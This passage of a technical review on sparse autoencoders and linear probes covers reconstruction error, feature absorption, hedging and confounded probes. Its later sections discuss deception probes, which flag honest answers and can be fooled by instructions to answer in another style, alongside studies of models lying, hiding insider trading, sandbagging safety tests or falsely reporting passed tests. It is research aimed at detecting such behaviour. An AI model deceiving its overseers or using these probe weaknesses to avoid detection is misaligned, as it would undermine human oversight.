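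These gaps are small. A new SAE could still explain about 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error has some structure. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A slower but better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

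These measurements date from October 2024. Later work has changed the training data of SAEs more than their size. In August 2025, O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed reported training SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in total. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones and left less linear error. The remaining error was smaller and a larger share of it was nonlinear, so specialising seems to help mainly with the linear error, which already looked like missing features. The comparison favours the specialised SAEs because it concerns the subject they trained on. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a specialised SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its subject requires, but the results don't support a claim that strong, because nonlinear error remains.

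The text an SAE is trained on also matters in post-training. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs trained on pretraining text had no latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data did. A developer who wants to correct how an assistant refuses requests could search a large, well-made SAE trained on pretraining text and find no latent to edit.

Muhamed and colleagues showed that a better SAE can make a correction more complete. They used a small classifier, built on Pythia-70M, that had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They removed latents that encoded gender. With SAEs fine-tuned on related text, accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 12.5% higher than with general-purpose SAEs. However, they chose the latents using a balanced set of biographies that included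 male nurses and female professors, and a developer with the same problem may not have such a set.

### Is the error unusually damaging?

Wes Gurnee argued in 2024 that SAE errors are "pathological". He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. This seemed to mean that SAEs lose precisely the information the model depends on, and that lower reconstruction error might not make them more faithful.

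The objection is that random points are a poor baseline for SAE errors, because most directions in activation space correspond to nothing the model computes, and moving along them may do little. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) provides evidence that GPT-2 reacts more to a shift towards another real activation than to a shift in a random direction. So Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), compared SAE errors with the difference between two real activations. According to Engels and colleagues, the extra damage from SAE errors disappears with this baseline.

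Both measurements can be correct. An SAE's error does more harm than random noise of the same length, and about as much as an ordinary change in what the model is representing. The reply counters the suggestion that SAEs fail in a uniquely bad way, but the loss of performance in GPT-4 is the same whichever baseline is used. The dispute is also based on results from GPT-2, which is far smaller than the models that developers now correct.

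### What an edit does with the error

A developer who changes latents usually adds *e* back, as Jørgensen and Hansen do when they clamp a latent, so the edit leaves *e* unchanged. Let *u* be the unit vector in the target's direction, and suppose the activation contains 10 units of *u*, 7 in the latents and 3 in *e*. Setting those latents to zero removes the 7 units but leaves the other 3, which later layers can still use.

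Stronger steering could cancel those 3 units by pushing a latent below zero, which works if the SAE misses the same amount everywhere. On a token where the latents capture all 10 units, the same push overshoots and leaves −3. Since the size of the error depends strongly on context, the uncorrected remainder may be concentrated in certain kinds of text, which would make it a systematic error that more data does not average out.

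The developer cannot work out the size of this remainder from the amount of dark matter, because that amount is an average over everything the model represents. When dark matter is 20%, the latents may contain nearly all of a common feature and none of a rare one.

Alternatively, the developer can drop *e* and pass on only the edited reconstruction. This removes the 3 missed units, along with everything else the SAE failed to rebuild, including information unrelated to the target. Gao and colleagues' result for GPT-4 suggests how much this can harm a model, even when no latents are edited. An assistant corrected this way might agree with fewer false claims partly because it had become worse at language in general.

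| | Error added back | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the target in the latents | Removed | Removed |
| Part of the target in the error | Stays | Removed |
| Unrelated information in the error | Stays | Removed |

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) traced what information the error carries in one task. Gemma 2 2B has to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where "go" is correct because the subject is "girls". On their scale, 1 is the model's normal preference for the correct verb, and 0 is its preference when every latent and error term is set to its average over the dataset.

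Replacing only the error terms at the last word with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced the score to 0.13. The errors in layers 14 to 17 mattered most. Kutsyk and Hua then kept these averages in place and restored some later latents to their original values. Restoring a single latent for plural subjects at layer 18 had no effect, but restoring 25 latents at that layer raised the score to about 0.6, and restoring as few as three from layers 16 to 21 brought it back to about 1.

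Part of the information about the subject probably passed through the middle layers as reconstruction error and was captured by latents only in later layers. A developer who edited latents in the middle layers and added the error back would have missed this information, but might have caught it by editing a few layers later. Kutsyk and Hua favour the explanation that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, so each layer's SAE receives only a partly built feature. They did not test this directly, and the errors may instead contain complete features that the SAEs missed.

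The study describes its results as preliminary. It covers one grammatical task and only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. It also does not separate linear from nonlinear error, so it cannot show whether a wider or more specialised SAE could recover the missing information.

### Latents against ordinary probes

Another way to look for lost information is to compare how well a probe detects a property when trained on the full activation *x* and when trained on the latents, which contain only what the encoder keeps. The encoder cannot add information about the activation, but it can still help when labelled examples are scarce by giving the probe a few ready-made properties instead of thousands of raw numbers.

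In practice, that help has been unreliable. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than SAE-based ones, and it gave SAEs a lower priority in its research. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues examined SAE-based probes more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to the summary in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026), those probes did not consistently beat simple baselines.

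Earlier results had looked better for sparse autoencoders, partly because the baseline was weaker. Gao and colleagues searched for the best single latent on each of 61 classification tasks and found that latents did substantially better than single entries of the activation. An ordinary linear probe is a much stronger baseline because it combines all the entries.

An SAE-based probe's worse performance does not prove that the missing information is in the reconstruction error. Many of these probes use only a handful of latents, and the rest of the signal may be spread over hundreds of others. Both comparisons also tested only properties that someone had already thought of and labelled. Developers often use an SAE when they have no labels and do not know what they are looking for, and the comparisons provide little evidence about that use. But if a developer has good labels for the unwanted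 behaviour, these results are a reason to start with an ordinary probe.

Hua trained probes on the error *e* alone and found that they could detect ordinary concepts, such as whether a statement about a city was true. These probes at first outperformed probes trained on the full activation, but after a switch to standard logistic regression, accuracy rose for all the probes and those trained on the full activation did best. Kutsyk and colleagues call the probing inconclusive. The results do suggest that editing the latents can leave a readable trace of a concept in *e*, but not that the model uses that trace.

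### Projecting a weight change onto latents

Developers may also want to use an SAE to filter the weight changes from training, keeping only the part that concerns the intended skill. Lei and colleagues tried this in May 2026 on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model from Google. They fine-tuned it on 3,865 number theory problems and subtracted the old weights from the new ones. The difference is called a task vector, and adding all or part of it to the original model transfers some of what the training changed.

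They then found the latents that respond more strongly to number theory than to other kinds of mathematics, and projected the task vector onto the decoder directions of those latents. The projection kept only about 2.1% of the task vector's norm with SAEs of 16,000 latents per layer, and 3.5% with 262,000. Lei and colleagues call this share "energy", which normally means the squared norm. On that measure, 3.5% becomes about 0.1%.

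| Change applied to the model | Accuracy on number theory |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| Whole task vector, all 34 layers | 30.0% |
| Projected task vector, selected layers | 33.9% |
| Whole task vector, 14 selected layers | 39.4% |

The gain from the projected version was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), though a small real effect is possible. The best result used an SAE only to choose the layers. Lei and colleagues selected layers containing a latent that activated at least four times as strongly on number theory as on the other domains, then applied the unfiltered change to those layers. They tried more than 30 configurations, so the size of the best result is probably somewhat inflated.

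SAE decoder directions describe activations, while a task vector describes changes to the weights that compute them, so the 97% loss does not mean that SAEs lose 97% of what a model knows about number theory. Lei and colleagues attribute the loss to this mismatch, but say that their measurements are consistent with the explanation and do not establish it independently. The number of directions also matters. With the smaller SAEs, no layer had more than 24 latents that met their criterion. If a change is spread evenly over 2,500 directions, projecting it onto any ten of them keeps only about 6% of its norm, however good the SAE is. The study also covers only one model and one field, and its code is not public.

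Such a filter can look precise to a developer while removing most of the correction. No latents represent the discarded part, so a check that uses the same SAE would not reveal what was in it. Only the accuracy test, which did not depend on the SAE, showed how little the filtered change had achieved.

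## Why do features stay silent on cases they should cover?

A feature can stay silent because of feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that the specific latent then also supplies the general property's direction. Absorption happens when one feature implies another, because SAEs are trained to use few active latents. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a latent for "short" can activate in place of the "starts with S" latent. This can happen even in an SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly.

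### How training produces the gaps

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial activations built from four features at right angles. One feature, the parent, was present in 25% of inputs, and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them exactly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features, the child, occur only with the parent, still in 5% of inputs. The parent's latent stopped activating on inputs that contained the child.

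A parent feature has direction *p* and its child has direction *c*, both of length 1. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs, adding *p* to the activation, and with the child in 5%, where together they add *p* + *c*. An SAE with one latent per feature needs one active latent for *p* and two for *p* + *c*, an average of 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input. But if the child latent's decoder direction is *p* + *c*, it can reconstruct the activation alone when both features occur. The parent latent can then stay at zero on those inputs, which lowers the average to 0.25.

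Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the one with the gap has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The parent latent now activates on 20 of every 25 inputs that contain its feature, so its recall (another name for the hit rate) is 80%.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that even partial absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the parent's encoder reads p − δc and the child's decoder writes c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activity on the child's inputs is 2 − δ, so training can lower the penalty by increasing δ all the way to 1. Their proof ignores the length of the decoder directions. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty that multiplies each latent's activity by that length. Under that penalty, the total falls from 2 to only about 1.41, so the incentive for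 full absorption is weaker but still present.

SAEs that fix the number of active latents have no such penalty, but when one latent stays silent, another can be active in its place, which improves reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found the same gap in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest latent activations across a batch of inputs.

The parent latent sometimes activates weakly on the child's cases instead of staying silent. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, its latent activated at only 0.22 on the child's cases where the true strength was 1, and not at all where the true strength was 0.75. The latent can also weaken when the child usually, but not always, occurs with the parent. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present. A developer who counts only activations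 above some threshold could miss these weakened cases too.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a spelling task, where the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the line for a new word. One of Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the model has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, and had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of a latent's activations that are correct.

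Latent 6510 was silent on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. The cosine between latent 1085's decoder direction and a linear probe for "starts with S" was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is on S-words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

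Two ablation tests, which remove a latent's contribution, showed that the model used this direction. The researchers measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test on the remainder. The effect disappeared, so latent 1085 had influenced the spelling through its "starts with S" component, not through anything else it represents about the word.

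### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if the probe identified the first letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter were silent, and one other latent had a far larger effect on the answer than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with the number of latents and fell as L0 increased.

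*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a very high absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. It also reports absorption outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, a latent for female words was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was silent on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents.

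Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that the strict criteria probably undercount absorption, because they exclude partial absorption and cases that several latents share. They also could not apply the test beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a different token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a version that catches partial and shared absorption. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this version measures each latent's contribution to the probe's direction directly, without ablation. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

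Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes the latents less precise. First-letter latents in Gemma SAEs with low L0 missed many words but were usually right when active. Those in SAEs with high L0 detected more words but had more false positives. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though it varied by letter. No SAE latent did as well as the linear probe.

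### What absorption does to a correction

The toy model shows what happens when a developer tries to remove the parent or the child by setting its latent to zero. The SAE's reconstruction error is zero here, so adding the error back changes nothing.

| Edit | Parent occurs alone (20% of inputs) | Parent and child occur together (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the parent latent | Parent removed | Nothing changes |
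| Zero the child latent | Nothing changes | Both removed |
| Zero both latents | Parent removed | Both removed |
| Remove the parent latent's direction from the activation | Parent removed | Parent removed, child stays |

Zeroing the parent latent leaves the parent feature at full strength in all of the child's cases. Zeroing the child latent also removes the parent feature from those cases, even if the developer wanted to remove only the child. Zeroing both latents removes the parent feature everywhere, but it removes the child feature too.

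The last edit in the table avoids the problem because absorption distorts the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction intact. The edit subtracts the activation's component along that direction, whether or not the latent is active. In a real SAE, the direction may not be accurate enough for this to work. The cosine similarity between latent 6510 and the "starts with S" probe is about 0.6. If the probe's direction is the true one, removing latent 6510's direction would leave about 64% of the feature in place.

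Clamping the latent to a negative value also affects the absorbed cases, but it overshoots where the latent was already active, as it does with features that the SAE misses. A clamp at −1 cancels the parent in the child's cases but leaves −p where the parent occurs alone.

Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter the model gave for a word by zeroing the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, the edits had a substantial effect on average, but they changed the model's answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Edits also worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Absorption would explain both findings, but the experiment does not establish that it was the cause.

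Suppose an SAE has a "deception" latent, and a model gives 1,000 deceptive answers, of which 200 falsely report that some software passed its tests. Such reports are common enough in the SAE's training data to have their own latent, which has absorbed the deception direction. The developer zeroes the deception latent. Even if this corrected every answer on which the latent was active, the 200 false test reports would remain. The correction would look complete in a behavioural test without programming questions. Reading the deception latent again would not reveal the problem, because it was inactive on those 200 answers from the start.

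The developer could zero the test-report latent too, but that would also remove information about the tests that the model may need to report them truthfully. If the developer used the deception latent to filter training data, the examples it systematically misses would stay in the data.

No one has labels for deception as reliable as those for first letters, so developers can't use the spelling results to estimate what share of deception cases a latent would miss. The results do show that a latent can seem correct on the examples that activate it most, which are the ones people usually inspect, and still miss whole groups of cases.

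### Splitting

Feature splitting also replaces a general latent with narrower ones, but these are easier to recognise. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A developer who wants to remove "starts with L" can zero both, and the correction is incomplete only if they miss one.

A developer with labelled examples can check for missing pieces. Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted any rise in the F1 score above 0.03 as a split. For "L", the second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. This method would have missed latent 1085, which barely improves the classifier because it covers only one word. A feature can also have both faults, and then all the split latents together still leave gaps.

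### Different dictionaries for the same model

Both faults depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that some size gives the right list of features. Such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into simpler ones.

They tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a transplanted latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Most latents unlike any in the smaller SAE improved the reconstruction. In one pair of SAEs for GPT-2 small, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

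"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents to test whether those latents were atomic. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini identified the latent among five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdowns are far from complete. But the Einstein example resembles absorption, since zeroing that latent would remove part of "scientist" and "starts with E" as well as Einstein.

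Some of these composite latents combine features that don't imply each other. A small SAE might represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own latent and activate only one. A developer looking for "blue" would then have to find three latents, and zeroing them would also remove the shapes. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the best one for the task, but their method doesn't identify that size in advance. They studied only GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

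Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the others.

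Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a developer who finds no latent for an unwanted behaviour might find one by training another SAE with a different seed. However, the share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose added SAEs.

Absorption is probably not the main reason for these differences. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds when more latents were active at once, whereas absorption is worse when fewer are active. SAEs trained with a penalty on latent activity also agreed more across seeds than SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, which may explain why earlier studies reported over 90% agreement on GPT-2.

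### Hedging in narrow SAEs

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features into the latents it has. The reconstruction term causes this mixing, not the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the same parent and child. If that latent represents only the parent, the reconstruction omits the child on the 5% of inputs that contain it, and the average squared error is 0.05 × 1² = 0.05. If its decoder direction is p + 0.2c, the SAE wrongly adds a fifth of the child on the 20% of inputs where the parent appears alone, but recovers a fifth of it on the other 5%. The error is then 0.20 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.04. The mixed latent represents the parent less accurately, but training moves the latent toward this mixture because the error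 is 20% lower. In the researchers' own experiment with these frequencies, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few active latents | Pressure to reconstruct accurately |
| When it occurs | One feature implies another, and both have latents | Two features are correlated, and one has no latent |
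| Worse in | Wide SAEs | Narrow SAEs |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent on some cases | Mixed with other features |

Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. Features that merely tend to occur together can merge, and if two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. An edit to such a latent acts along a slightly wrong direction every time it is applied. If the latent mixes in a quarter of one other feature, its cosine with the target is still 0.97, but a latent may mix in many features. With a tenth of each of 50 others, the cosine would be about 0.82, and removing the latent's direction would leave a third of the target in place.

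To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If hedging had mixed other features into the old latents, the old latents' directions should shift as the new ones take over those features. On Gemma 2 2B, the shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than ordinary probes.

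Lowering L0 does not help either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, on artificial data, an SAE with too few active latents mixed correlated features because this gave better reconstruction than learning the correct, separate features.

### SAEs designed to reduce absorption

The best-documented remedy is the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 latents into five nested sets, the smallest containing the first 2,048, and trained each set to reconstruct the activation on its own. In the toy model, suppose the smallest set contains the parent latent but not the child's. On an input containing p + c, that set's squared error is 1 if the parent latent is active and 2 if it is silent. This increase in error normally outweighs the benefit of lower activity.

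Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with a standard BatchTopK SAE of the same size on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better than other SAEs in tests that resemble a correction. In one, much like Muhamed and colleagues' experiment with professors and nurses, removing its latents for gender restored more of a biased classifier's accuracy. In another, removing its latents for one class of text interfered less with detecting other classes. For a developer who wants to edit latents, two percentage points of explained variance seem a small loss compared with these gains.

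Another drawback, harder to see in the reconstruction score, is that the smallest nested sets hedge because they are in effect narrow SAEs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave the inner sets less weight in training. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, so with the right weight the two errors can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner set gave almost perfect latents.

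On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers gave each nested set 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This weighting scored better than both the standard and the Matryoshka design on feature splitting, classification with a few latents and one test of concept removal, while absorption stayed low. A second test of concept removal favoured heavier inner weights, a result they could not explain. They also showed that a single set of weights can't always balance the two errors for every feature.

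Later designs try to reduce absorption without losing reconstruction accuracy. *C²R* (2026) trains a BatchTopK SAE with an added term for consistency across samples, and reports the lowest absorption and splitting among designs with high reconstruction accuracy. The comparison excludes Matryoshka SAEs because they reconstruct less accurately, so it doesn't show that the new design has less absorption than they do.

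Small differences between such scores may mean little. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that benchmarks based on real language models are too noisy to tell improved designs apart, and they propose artificial data with known features as a minimum test. A drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is much harder to attribute to noise. However, that drop was measured on first letters, and most other designs are evaluated on the same test, including the hierarchical one in *Tree SAE* (2026). *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. A developer correcting deception would need another version of the test, with labelled examples from every setting in which the deception latent should be active.

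## When does a probe detect something other than its target?

Training on labelled examples prevents the absorption that affects SAE latents, but a probe can use any property that separates the two labelled groups. If the deceptive examples are also more theatrical than the honest ones, the probe may learn to detect theatricality. A property that accompanies the target in this way is a spurious correlate, and a probe that relies on one is confounded.

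### How training produces a confounded probe

Suppose a developer collects deceptive answers by telling a model to play dishonest characters, and honest answers by asking it plain questions. The two groups differ in both honesty and register, the tone the model adopts when it plays a part. Let *u* and *w* be perpendicular unit vectors, with *u* the direction for deception and *w* the direction for the role-play register. On average, the activations for deceptive examples are 1 unit further along *u* and 2 units further along *w* than those for honest examples. Otherwise, the activations vary randomly with a variance of 1 in every direction.

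Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, weights each direction by the difference between the group averages divided by the variance within the groups. The weights here are 1 and 2, so the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is

v = (u + 2w) / √5

Its cosine with deception is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

As before, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing gives 0.5. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the two averages are *d* apart, the difference between two randomly drawn scores has mean *d* and variance 2. Therefore

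AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. For the confounded probe, *d* is √5 on examples like those in training, 1/√5 when every answer has the same register, and −3/√5 when the honest answers are the theatrical ones.

| Test examples | Confounded probe | Pure deception direction |
|---|---|---|
| Collected as in training | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Same register throughout | 0.62 | 0.76 |
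| Honest answers theatrical, deceptive ones plain | 0.17 | 0.76 |

A developer who compared the two probes on held-out examples from the same collection would choose the confounded one, because it separates those examples better. The last row shows that a probe's performance can fall far below chance even when the model's representation of deception has not changed.

Even a small share of counterexamples in the training data helps. If 10% of the deceptive examples lacked the register and 10% of the honest ones had it, the same formula would give a cosine of 0.65. At 25% the cosine would be 0.87, and at 50%, where register no longer predicts the label, it would be 1.

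Sometimes a probe's target and another property match in every training example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model has access to a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the correct answer in the game are always the same. A probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either one, and no number of ally trials would show which.

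Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, which means it detected the false answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded from them. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties. The ambiguity doesn't always produce a reversal. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

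### What a high score leaves open

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "run", for example, had the same meaningless tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The test measures a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

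| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have reached much of its score by memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random tags is a rather trivial task, unlike natural language, because the best possible solution is pure memorisation.

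A probe with high selectivity can still detect a spurious correlate. A role-play register, for example, is a real property of the activations, and a linear probe can detect it without memorising anything. The control has to target the suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes such a control for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might detect only position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 probes did better on the real ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

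The same test would reveal the problem in the role-play example, where every theatrical answer is deceptive and every plain one is honest. Shuffling the deception labels within each register would change nothing, so selectivity would be zero. From this the developer would learn that the data can't separate the two properties.

Even a probe that reads exactly the right property shows only that a classifier can recover the information, not that the model uses it. Suppose the later layers respond to an activation *x* only through one weighted sum, rᵀx. Moving the activation by αv changes that sum by α(rᵀv), which is zero if *v* is at right angles to *r*, however well *v* predicts deception. Activations can hold unused information, such as traces of earlier words. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a leftover copy of it.

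Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this difference by steering. Directions that predicted truth in a single domain, such as logic or fiction, made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. A direction that predicted truth across all their domains slightly worsened the model's performance. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it.

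### Deception probes outside their training data

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. They followed both instructions with the same true statement, such as a fact about blue whales, and trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe would not learn whether the finished statement was true instead.

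They then tested this probe and several others in situations where the model had a reason to deceive, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test (sandbagging). Reported AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression best separated deceptive answers from unrelated conversations, while the methods performed about equally at separating deceptive answers from honest ones. However, the instruction-trained probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

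The training method may explain this. The two groups of training examples contain identical statements and differ only in the instruction, so the probe could have learned to detect either an intention to deceive or just a prompt about dishonesty.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence that deception probes may detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. He asked four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, factual questions under honest and deceptive instructions, and trained probes on the models' own answers. The best probe for each size reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the cases with deceptive instructions, the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly, and the probes scored these cases just as highly. For the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 on the false answers and 0.998 on the correct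 ones. The probe may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but a detector of deceptive prompts would give the same result.

Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, poetic, sarcastic and formal academic. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model. He suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probe had learned.

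Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the wording of the instructions affects probe performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of true statements, the tokens used and the layer. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC (71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B), the layer for 2.7% and the statements for 2.5%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and they tried only three layers on Gemma. Still, changing the statements made little difference, as one would expect if the probes learned mainly from the instructions.

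One of their examples shows the kind of error this can cause. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out. Someone asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard instruction-trained probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the truth is out of character for a spokesperson. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies rates the same answer as honest. The standard probe also flags a lot of harmless fiction as deceptive.

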